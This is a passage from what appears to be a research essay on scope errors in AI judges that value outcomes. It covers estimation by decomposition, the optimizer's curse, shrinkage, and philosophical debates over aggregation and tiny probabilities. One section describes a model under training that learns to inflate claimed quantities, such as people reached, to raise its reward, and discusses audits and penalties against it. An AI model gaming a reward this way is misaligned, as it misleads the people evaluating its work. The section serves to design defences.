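| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
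| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Estimating from parts helped on five of the six large numbers, though the improvement was statistically significant on only three. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. The median error ratio across the six problems fell from about 27 to about 8.5, roughly a threefold improvement.

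People's direct estimates tended to be far too low on some of these problems. The middle half of the estimates for car accidents ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, when the true figure was 24 million. These underestimates resemble a model judge's weak response to quantity, and splitting the problem helped most where they occurred.

Decomposition made estimates worse on three of the four small-number problems, but only the decline on Argentine immigration was significant. That problem included an estimate of the US population, which people misjudged by a median factor of about 2. The parts were no easier to estimate than the answer, and their errors were not independent. Three quarters of the resulting estimates were above about 4,000, when the correct answer was 2,800, so errors in the parts evidently did not cancel.

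In a later review of the research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors and recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or amounts in an unfamiliar unit. Each additional factor also adds its own variance, so splitting "severity" into five multiplied components only helps if the judge can estimate them much more accurately than severity itself. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, similarly warn that how far a quantity is split and how the parts are recombined can both significantly change the result.

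A model judge's task is easier in one respect, because a description often gives the quantities that these participants usually had to estimate. But the participants' questions had correct answers, while unit values can't be looked up, so an experiment of this kind can't show how large a judge's errors in unit values are.

### Splitting a probability into cases

Errors behave differently when a calculation adds its parts. Suppose a judge has to estimate the chance that a water filter works, which depends on whether the season is wet or dry:

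P(works) = P(wet) × P(works if wet) + P(dry) × P(works if dry)

If wet and dry seasons are equally likely, the result is the average of the two seasonal estimates. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average has an error with a standard deviation of about 7 points. This makes it more reliable than a direct estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The advantage disappears if the judge makes the same mistake for both seasons, or if the seasonal estimates are much noisier than a direct estimate.

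In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) made this comparison more general by deriving an expression for the random error in a combined probability from the characteristics of its components and comparing it with the error in a direct estimate. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) did the same for values built by adding scores on several attributes, and identified the conditions under which decomposition makes those values more consistent.

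*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from the students' conditional estimates were more accurate than their direct estimates, and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. This supports having a model judge split an uncertain probability into cases that together cover every possibility, but not having it multiply a long chain of uncertain factors.

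### Judges that score claims or criteria separately

Researchers have also tested whether model judges do better when they assess an answer in parts. These studies split judgments by claim or criterion rather than by quantity, so they provide only indirect evidence about scope errors.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared prompts for judging whether a reference text supports an answer fully, partly or not at all. One prompt had the judge list the answer's claims and check each against the reference. A second, similarly detailed prompt gave the judge a rubric that included completeness and told it not to list claims. A third had the judge list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covered them. The study used three datasets, each with 400 answers to 200 questions. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy.

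| Dataset | Claims in the answer | Whole-answer rubric | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous questions with several right answers) | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

On ASQA and QAMPARI, all four judges tested did better with the rubric than by checking the answer's claims. The gap on ASQA ranged from 7 to 16 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, checking claims did slightly better, but the difference was significant for only two judges.

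Much of the gap is explained by how Zhang built the incomplete answers, which contained only half of the correct items, so every claim in them could be true. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of the incomplete ASQA answers when it checked their claims, compared with 87 percent when it worked from the reference. The ranking also depended on what counted as a good answer. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some incomplete ones as correct. Against those labels, checking the answer's claims beat the rubric by one or two answers for each of the three judges compared.

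A structured form for valuing outcomes could have the same weakness. If the judge lists only the effects that a proposal mentions, it can value each one correctly and still miss a serious side effect. A list of effects to consider, written independently of the proposal, would work more like the check against the reference.

Other work supports scoring by criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey that argues for explicit rubrics, cites evidence that checklists of separately verifiable items consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. In *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models rate texts from 1 to 5 on several criteria, then weighted each criterion by how well it separated highly rated texts from poorly rated ones.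 They report that the resulting scores correlated better with outside signals than scores from the methods they compared. But they also note that model scores cluster around the middle of the scale and that averaging several runs cannot restore variation missing from those runs, so splitting by criterion does not remove the clustering.

Scoring each criterion separately may not matter much by itself. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models apply rubrics both one criterion at a time and as a whole. The paper's main conclusions, about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, held in both modes.

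Their results are more informative about shared errors. When Jev, one of the classifiers, was confidently wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect noise in the human labels or conventions the rubric didn't state. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that judges from different companies make independent mistakes.

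For averages of several judges' unit values, the arithmetic is simple. If each of k judges has an error variance of σ² in logarithms, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

Adding judges reduces only the second term. If each judge is uncertain by a factor of 2 and r is 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges leaves the average uncertain by a factor of about 1.9.

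### Why the highest total is usually too high

Developers usually compute totals to rank many options and pick the one with the highest total. Errors affect that choice differently from how they affect a single total.

Suppose 100 programmes are equally good, and the natural logarithm of each total has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the calculation with three uncertain inputs. The programme with the largest positive error will rank first. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so that programme's total overstates its value by a factor of about e^(2.5 × 1.2), or 20.

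Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Even if a judge's estimates are correct on average across all options, the estimate for the chosen option will on average be too high, because choosing the highest estimate favours options the judge has overestimated. The table shows how the overstatement grows with the number of equally good options and with the size of the error.

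| Number of options | One input uncertain by a factor of 2 | Three such inputs, independent errors | Three such inputs, perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 times | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 100 | 5.7 times | 20 times | 180 times |
| 1,000 | 9.5 times | 49 times | 850 times |

If the options really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The inflated total can still do harm if someone uses it to decide whether the programme is worth its price, or to compare it with an alternative that has been assessed more carefully. When some options are more uncertain than others, the curse also affects the choice itself, because poorly understood options have more extreme totals and so rank first more often.

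### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards a typical value for options of its kind, and to move uncertain estimates further. Let M be the median true value of such options, τ (tau) the standard deviation of their true values in logarithms, and σ the standard deviation of the error. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate T* is

ln T* = w × ln T + (1 − w) × ln M

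w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The formula is equivalent to T* = M × (T/M)^w. If there is no error, w is 1 and the total does not change. If all options are equally good, w is 0 and every total moves to M.

Suppose a typical health programme is worth 1,000 healthy years and true values vary by a factor of 2, so τ is 0.69. If the calculation has three independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2, then σ² is 3τ² and w is 1/4. A computed total of 20,000 healthy years then shrinks to 1,000 × 20^(1/4), or about 2,100.

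Another programme is better studied, with a total of 6,000 and only one uncertain input. Its w is 1/2, so its corrected estimate is 1,000 × 6^(1/2), or about 2,400. It ranks above the previous programme even though its original total was less than a third as large. Both corrected estimates are medians. The expected values give the same order, at about 2,800 for this programme and 2,500 for the previous one.

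Applying this correction to the whole total can bring the scope error back. With w at 1/4, a tenfold increase in the number of people raises the corrected total by a factor of only 1.8, which is far too little if the number is reliable. The developer should instead shrink the uncertain inputs, such as the unit value and the probability, and then multiply by the known quantity.

By the same reasoning, a judge that reacts weakly to an unsupported claim of helping 5 million people may be sensibly discounting the claim. Anyone measuring a scope exponent should therefore tell the judge that the numbers are accurate.

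Shrinkage also needs a realistic value for σ, and a judge's stated confidence may not supply one. People, at least, are overconfident about their estimates. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, participants who estimated from parts expected 32.6 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 9.0 percent were. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students predicted how long projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1 percent tails of their predictions, and splitting the projects into subtasks didn't help. If σ is too small, w is too large and the top total stays inflated.

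A developer can instead repeat each valuation with different wordings and measure how much the answers vary. Subtracting that error variance from the variance of the totals across options gives an estimate of τ². This method misses any bias that all the wordings share, and shrinking towards an average from the same biased judge will not remove it.

### Inflated quantities under optimization

The optimizer's curse arises even when nobody tries to influence the estimates. It gets worse when a developer trains a system to produce options with high totals, because the system can change the inputs.

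Suppose a language model writes proposals for aid programmes, and training rewards it in proportion to the computed total. Adding one digit to change "5 million people" to "50 million people" multiplies the reward by ten, while making the programme 10 percent better for each person takes more work and raises the reward by only 10 percent. Training reinforces whatever increases the reward, so it will favour inflated quantities if nothing checks them, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

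A compressed score limits this gain. With a scope exponent of 0.2, the extra digit raises the score by a factor of only 1.6. Suppose one proposal does twice as much good per person as another that reaches the same number of people. Under linear aggregation, the weaker proposal can match the better one by doubling the number of people it claims to reach. With an exponent of 0.2, it would have to claim 32 (2^5) times as many, which is easier to notice.

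But with compression, a proposal that really would reach ten times as many people also gains only a factor of 1.6. Proposers also still have an incentive to exaggerate severity and probability if the judge doesn't compress them. A value function with an upper bound would limit the gain too, but only by ignoring real differences above the bound.

Converting the final total to a logarithm has a more limited effect. It doesn't change the order of the options, so it offers no protection when the developer picks the highest, but it can help in training that maximises average reward. Suppose a model exaggerates a thousandfold in one proposal out of 100. Under the linear total, its average reward rises about elevenfold, far more than it would gain from making every proposal 10 percent better. With a base-10 logarithm, the exaggeration adds 0.03 to the average score, while the 10 percent improvement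 adds 0.04. However, a model that exaggerates a thousandfold every time still gains 3 points.

Checking the quantities addresses the problem more directly. A program's check that a number appears in the source text is useless if the system under training wrote that text. The quantity should come from data that the system cannot change, or at least be held below an outside limit, such as the number of typhoid cases recorded in the region.

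If random audits catch 90 percent of inflated proposals and give them a reward of zero, a thousandfold exaggeration still earns on average 100 times the honest reward. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the penalty has to grow with the claimed quantity.

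## When the whole is not the unit value times the number

A computed total can be wrong even when every input is accurate and nobody has inflated anything. Multiplying a unit value v by a number n is correct only under three assumptions:

- The units are alike, or v is their true average.
- The value of each unit does not depend on how many others there are. Philosophers and economists call this condition separability.
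- Small values add up without limit, so enough of them outweigh any large one.

Each assumption holds in some cases and fails, or arguably fails, in others. When one fails, a judge that multiplies makes its own scope error, usually by responding too strongly to quantity.

### Units that differ

Multiplying a unit value by a count can give the wrong total when the judge values one kind of case and the count includes others. Differences between units don't matter if the unit value is a true average, such as one for fevers that includes the rare deaths. Suppose an eye clinic has 1,000 patients and treats the worst cases first. The first 200 are blind and each lose 0.19 healthy years per year, while the other 800 have moderate vision loss and each lose 0.03. Curing everyone gains 200 × 0.19 + 800 × 0.03 = 62 healthy years for each year the benefit lasts. A judge that valued the first patient's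 cure and multiplied by 1,000 would get 190. Many programmes start with the most urgent cases and move on to milder ones as they grow, so this error tends to favour large programmes. The judge can avoid it by giving each group its own entry in the calculation.

The moral value of a benefit can also depend on who receives it. Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Their totals are still sums, but a judge has to identify who receives each unit before assigning it a value.

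### When one more is worth less, or more

For money, separability can hold across people but fail within one life. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, and everyone in a town earns $20,000 a year. An extra $1,000 raises one person's well-being by ln(21,000/20,000), or about 0.049, so giving $1,000 to each of 1,000 people produces a total gain of about 49. Giving the whole $1 million to one person produces a gain of ln(1,020,000/20,000), or about 3.9. A judge that valued "$1,000 for someone" once and multiplied by 1,000 would get the first total right but overestimate the second by a factor of about 12.

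The usual remedy is to count well-being instead of dollars, so that the unit value already accounts for the diminishing value of money to each person. This works because the thousandth recipient gains as much from $1,000 as the first, whatever the others receive.

Near a threshold, one more unit can be worth far more than the average. Suppose a species has 10,000 members and needs 100 to go on breeding. Each death counts as a loss of 1, and extinction adds 1,000,000. Killing 9,901 animals leaves 99, so the total loss is 1,009,901, about 100 times the 9,901 that multiplication gives. A judge can just as easily overstate the loss. If only 100 animals remain, the next death causes a loss of 1,000,001, and a judge that multiplied this by 50 deaths would count the extinction 50 times.

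Here the calculation needs one entry for the animals and a separate entry for the species, which is counted once. The same distinction may explain why answers in the bird study barely changed with the number of birds.

### Outcomes that add people

Some outcomes change how many people exist. On the total view in population ethics, a new happy life adds the same value whether a thousand or a trillion people exist already, so multiplication is correct. Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) described alternatives on which added lives count for less as the population grows. The value of a population of N people with average well-being A is then

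V = A × f(N)

where f rises more and more slowly. In Ng's version, each added life counts k times as much as the one before, with k slightly below 1:

f(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1) = (1 − k^N) / (1 − k)

This function never exceeds 1/(1 − k). If that limit is 10 billion, one more person at the average level counts about 45 percent as much in a population of 8 billion as in an empty world, and about 0.005 percent as much in a population of 100 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on whether N includes the dead, because more than 100 billion people have already lived.

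Such a view is attractive mainly because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a population of 10 billion people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If an excellent life has a well-being of 100 and a barely good one has 1, just over a trillion barely good lives have a higher total. With Ng's function and a limit of 10 billion, the excellent population scores about 630 billion, and no number of lives at level 1 can score more than 10 billion. Ng nevertheless concluded that impartial comparisons should use the plain total.

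On the average view, f is constant and only A matters. Adding a person with a welfare of 70 to a world that averages 80 then makes the world worse, even though that person is glad to be alive. Adding a person who is tortured makes a world better if everyone else in it suffers slightly more than that person does. Parfit added that the value of having a child would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. Views like Hurka's and Ng's face a milder form of these problems, because they behave almost like the average view once N is large.

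All of these views agree with multiplication when the population is fixed. If n existing people each gain u, the average rises by n × u/N and the value by n × u × f(N)/N, both of which are proportional to n. These views therefore give a judge no reason to value curing n people of a disease at less than n times the value of curing one. They matter only for outcomes that change the number of people who ever live, such as founding a colony in space or preventing human extinction.

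### Jones and the World Cup

The third assumption, that small values can always add up to outweigh a large one, is the most controversial. T. M. Scanlon's best-known case against it is in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998; quoted in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means shutting off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he has to wait. Scanlon concludes that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

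Linear aggregation can't give that answer for every audience. If Jones's hour of pain is as bad as 10 million people each missing 15 minutes of football, he has to wait when 11 million are watching. A higher exchange rate only raises the number. (Bertram, posting during the 2006 World Cup, joked that the case fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions.)

Scanlon holds that an action must be justifiable to each person separately. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance. But a rule against ever adding across people seems too strict, since most people think it is better to save five lives than one, and that a town should build a playground where more children will use it.

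Many philosophers therefore defend limited aggregation, the view that harms add up only if they are serious enough compared with the competing harm. In Frances Kamm's standard example, a rescuer can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them would also cure a bystander's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat should not decide who lives.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The rule discards every claim that is too weak relative to the strongest competing one, adds up the rest by strength, and chooses the option with the larger sum. Suppose saving a life has a strength of 1,000, preventing paraplegia 300 and preventing a headache 0.001, and the rule ignores claims below a tenth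 of the strongest. Preventing four cases of paraplegia then takes priority over saving one life. Saving one life takes priority over preventing a trillion headaches, because the rule discards the headache claims even though their total strength would be a billion.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, justifies the cut-off by appeal to what people may do for themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine to save themselves, even if it could save a stranger's life instead, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is not relevant to death. Voorhoeve notes that Kamm doubts that paraplegia is relevant to death in every context. Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that this test creates a spurious link between aggregation and egoism, because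 someone who thinks morality permits more selfishness has to count weaker claims as relevant and so accept more aggregation.

Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. They judged whether a large enough number of paraplegias should take priority over a young adult's life, and whether a large enough number of one-day headaches should. 63.9 percent of respondents said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, and 31.2 percent said no to both. Only 4.1 percent said yes to both, as linear aggregation requires. The sample probably overrepresents people interested in this debate, but the results are still evidence that familiarity with philosophy does not by itself lead people to multiply the harm by the number of people affected.

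A judge that followed Voorhoeve's rule could not give a headache a fixed unit value, because the headache's weight would be 0.001 when the alternative is another headache and zero when the alternative is a death. The judge would therefore need the full list of options before it could score any of them.

### From death to headaches in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough headaches are worse than a death. His argument never compares the two directly. It moves from each harm to a slightly milder one that many more people suffer. If a thousand times as many cases of the milder harm are always worse, the steps might be:

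1. One death is less bad than 1,000 mutilations.
2. A thousand mutilations are less bad than a million broken ankles.
3. A million broken ankles are less bad than a billion sprained ankles.
4. A billion sprained ankles are less bad than a trillion mild headaches.

"Less bad than" seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C. It follows that one death is less bad than a trillion headaches. The numbers are illustrative, and anyone who doubts a step can use larger numbers or add more steps.

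An opponent can reject one of the steps. Norcross asks whether anyone really believes that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds rejecting a step lower in the sequence even less plausible. Rejecting a step may be easier to accept if values have upper limits, though. One might hold that a thousand sprains are worse than one broken ankle, but that no number of sprains is worse than a million broken ankles. This view gives up separability, because the billionth sprain adds less than the first.

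Another response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have done. Norcross illustrates the problem with this using a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If each option is worse than one of the others, any choice the driver makes is wrong. Calling headaches and deaths incomparable does not help either, because it gives no reason to permit the headaches and forbid the death.

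Defenders of limited aggregation can also separate which outcome is better from what someone ought to do. They can grant that a trillion headaches are worse than one death and still hold that a rescuer should save the life, because no headache sufferer has a strong enough claim. On this view, a model judge may have to add up the headaches when it rates outcomes and ignore them when it rates actions.

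The argument also has a logical gap. Even if enough cases of any given harm can outweigh some worse harm, the steps might never reach death, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... never reaches 1. John Broome raised this point about a related version of the argument. The problem doesn't arise if a short list of familiar harms is enough to reach death, as it seems to be here. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption, and also rejects the analogy Norcross uses to support his conclusion.

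That analogy concerns speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very likely save many lives each year and make travel somewhat less convenient, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross concludes that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of many small benefits. The victims of a higher limit are unknown in advance, but he argues that killing people is no better when nobody can tell who they were. A defender of limited aggregation could answer that drivers share both the risk and the convenience, while Jones gains nothing from the match.

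Limited aggregation also has trouble when choices come in sequence. Joe Horton argues that it gives unacceptable verdicts in cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that similar cases arise without any risk, and attributes the conflict to certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with intuitions about other cases, such as those where either of two options is permissible.

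### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for adding up well-being is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and prospects whose results are uncertain. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, so that a numerical utility can represent them.
- The moral ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
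- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good. If some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better. This is the Pareto principle.

It follows that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N·u_N

with every weight positive. If the ranking is also impartial between people, and their utilities are on a common scale, the weights are equal.

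A simple case shows how the premises force proportionality. A thousand people have the same disease, and each cares only about their own health. Under one plan, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone recovers, and otherwise nobody does. Under the other, a lottery picks one person, who recovers for certain. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery either way, so everyone is indifferent and the plans are equally good. If V(n) is the value of n recoveries and V(0) = 0, then

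V(1,000) / 1,000 = V(1)

so a thousand recoveries are worth exactly a thousand times one. A judge with a scope exponent of 0.5 would rate the first plan at about 3 percent of the second, although no patient has any reason to prefer either.

Proportionality comes from combining expected-utility theory with the Pareto principle, which ties the value of a prospect to what it offers each person. Expected-utility theory alone doesn't require proportionality.

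Critics have rejected or questioned every part of this argument. An egalitarian may prefer the first plan because everyone ends up equally well off, and someone else may prefer the second because it is certain to help someone. Both deny that equal prospects for each person make the plans equally good. Peter Diamond (1967) objected to applying the expected-utility axioms to the moral ranking. If two people need the same indivisible treatment, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but under the axioms the coin toss is no better when the two outcomes are equally good.

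Amartya Sen and later John Weymark questioned the interpretation of Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices under risk, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure how well off people are, let alone that dollars, years or ratings from a model judge add up. Because the theorem assumes a fixed population, it also doesn't settle how to value added lives.

Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) similarly uses risk to argue against limited aggregation. It argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five would die, and that those risks are better than five million day-long headaches. One death is therefore better than five million headaches. A defender of limited aggregation can grant that people would accept the risk to escape their own headaches, but deny that this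 justifies one person's death to relieve other people's headaches.

### Does a life lose value when others are at stake?

Broome argues for separability more directly. When a choice leaves some people exactly as they would otherwise be, how well off they are should not affect which option is better. Together with continuity, roughly the assumption that tiny changes in well-being never cause jumps in value, this makes the value of an outcome a sum with one term for each person, provided there are at least three people:

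V = g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂) + … + g_N(w_N)

Here w is a person's well-being and g is its contribution to the total. The formula doesn't require g to be a straight line, so prioritarians can accept it. With the same g for everyone, equal gains from the same starting point are worth the same, and enough small gains outweigh any single large one. A defender of limited aggregation who ranks outcomes this way must therefore reject separability or continuity.

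Egalitarians reject separability because they think a gain to one person can be better or worse depending on what others have. Broome answers in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that unfairness harms the person who gets less than their share, so its badness belongs in that person's own term and the total can remain a sum. But a prompt that describes one patient in isolation omits what others received, so a model judge's unit value can't include the unfairness.

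Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and risks from AI, has argued less technically, in essays on scope neglect, that a life doesn't lose value when other lives are also at stake. Someone who pulls a child from a river and then learns that a ship has sunk elsewhere has no reason to think the child's life mattered less. If every life keeps its full value, a million deaths are a million times as bad as one.

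This is a persuasive objection to compressing numbers of deaths. A judge with an exponent of 0.2 values a million lives at about 16 times one life, and it is hard to see which of the million became less important, or why. But the final step assumes that the values of individual lives can be added together. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, an undated philosophy draft, rejects this assumption and compares moral significance with curiosity and sprinting ability. One person's curiosity doesn't shrink when other people are curious, but their curiosity can't be added into a total, and the abilities of ordinary runners don't add up to Usain Bolt's, however many runners there are. The draft admits that a thousand deaths seem disastrous in a way that one does not, which counts against the comparison.

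### Intuitions about very large numbers

The case against unlimited adding depends heavily on judgments about trillions of headaches or millions of viewers, and Broome thinks such judgments are worthless. In *Weighing Lives* (2004) he draws an analogy with bridge building. People could choose a log to cross a stream by eye because they had long experience with wood, but building steel bridges across wide rivers required theory. Similarly, nobody has experience with tens of billions of people. Pummer lists six other philosophers who have expressed similar distrust, from J. M. E. McTaggart in 1927 to Adam Cureton in 2009.

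The human evidence on scope partly supports this argument. People who judge by picturing a typical instance may well picture a trillion headaches much as they picture a thousand. If so, their refusal to trade a life for any number of headaches could be a scope error.

Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers this evidence, including people's diminishing sensitivity to lives lost or saved, and finds the case for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing. Pummer argues in *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013) that the claim that no number of tiny harms outweighs a terrible one has decent intuitive support, which does not require anyone to imagine the numbers. Someone may refuse to let one person die to prevent any number of headaches because no headache sufferer could reasonably ask another person to die for them, and this reason is the same for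 ten sufferers as for a trillion.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* poses a dilemma for limited aggregation. Imagine that a show starts a few minutes late for a googol people (10^100, more than the atoms in the observable universe) only because the stage manager was chatting. If the delay is a moral catastrophe, our ordinary intuitions about it are badly wrong, so we shouldn't rely on them to justify helping a collapsed stagehand at the audience's expense. If the delay hardly matters, interests do not seem to add up even when no stronger claim competes with them. The draft uses this dilemma to argue against ever adding interests together, while someone who shares Broome's distrust would use it to argue for always adding them. A defender of limited aggregation could reply that the delay is a very bad outcome but gives no one a claim that competes with the stagehand's.

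Distrust of intuition also isn't enough to establish linear aggregation. It removes a reason to reject the rule, but the case for it still depends on premises such as separability and the Pareto principle. These premises look strongest for similar serious harms to separate people, where limited aggregation also adds the harms together. Multiplication is therefore much safer for a thousand cases of blindness than for the earlier comparison of blindness with fevers.

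### Spelling out the consequences to a model

Explicit calculation draws a judge's attention to consequences, which could lead the judge to give them more weight than people would on reflection. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) provide limited evidence for this. They gave 22 language models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the description in one of three ways. A consequentialist version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule or the harm it would prevent, an emotional version described the suffering vividly, and a relational version replaced strangers with family or others close to the decision-maker.

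Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect, raising support for breaking the rule by 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for emotional descriptions and 12.2 for closer relationships.

Sauter and Schirmer report that larger closed-source models often behave in a "hyper-utilitarian" way. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm the ban would prevent moderately increased people's support for it, but moved some models from never choosing the ban to always choosing it.

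This finding comes from a qualitative reading of selected dilemmas, and the averages don't show a general overshoot. Closed-source models shifted by an average of 9.1 points on a larger set of 108 dilemmas, close to the human figure, and GPT-5.1 shifted by only 5.3 points on the full set of consequentialist versions. Most models also started out leaning towards following the rule, whereas people chose to break it 57 percent of the time, so a model could shift further. The overreaction isn't specific to consequences either, because adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to the same dilemma completely reversed the choices of some GPT-4 and Claude models.

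The survey responses are also a poor substitute for idealized judgment, because the participants were mostly young Europeans told to follow their gut feeling. The main experiment ran the models with reasoning off, although turning it on made little difference in most cases for the two models checked. Most importantly, the consequentialist versions stated benefits without varying the number of people affected, so the study can't show whether a model gives too much weight to quantity when shown a calculation. A direct test would vary that number, show the computed total in half of the prompts, and compare the models with people who had time to deliberate.

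## Very small probabilities of very large outcomes

Linear aggregation makes value proportional to both quantity and probability. Defenders of limited aggregation dispute the first assumption. Under the second, a 1 percent chance of an outcome counts for exactly a hundredth as much as the outcome itself. This is most controversial when the chance is tiny and the quantity is far beyond human experience.

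Suppose a judge can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-10^10 (ten billion) chance of saving 10^15 lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. The expected values are:

Certain option: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 lives

Gamble: 10^−10 × 10^15 = 100,000 lives

The gamble saves 100 times as many lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody. A judge with a scope exponent of 0.2 would choose the certain option, because it would value that option at about 4 and the gamble at 0.0000001. Correcting a judge's scope error may therefore lead it to start accepting such gambles. Compression doesn't remove the problem, though, because n^0.2 also rises without limit, and the same judge would take the gamble if it offered more than 10^53 lives at the same probability.

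A value function with an upper bound can reject the gamble however many lives it offers. One example is

V(n) = B × (1 − e^(−n/B))

where B is the highest value any number of lives can have. With B = 10^10, saving 1,000 lives is still worth almost exactly 1,000, but the gamble is worth only 10^−10 × 10^10, or about 1, and loses.

| Lives saved | Bounded value, B = 10^10 | Share of the linear value |
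|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 million | 999,950 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 952 million | 95% |
| 10 billion | 6.3 billion | 63% |
| 100 billion (10^11) | 9.9995 billion | 10% |
| 10^15 | 10 billion | 0.001% |

The last two rows show the drawback of this function. Saving 10^15 lives is worth less than 0.005 percent more than saving 10^11, although it saves 10,000 times as many people. A judge using the function would rather save 10^11 people for certain than take a 99.99 percent chance of saving 10^15.

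### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it first comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected payoff is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. Someone who ranked bets by expected payoff would pay any price to play, yet half of all games pay $2 and fewer than one in 500 pays more than $1,000.

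Daniel Bernoulli's classic answer is that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If the value of the prize rises with its logarithm, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But the problem returns if the prizes are in units of utility instead of dollars and utility has no upper bound. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. Bernoulli's answer also helps little when the prizes are lives saved, if the last life matters as much as the first.

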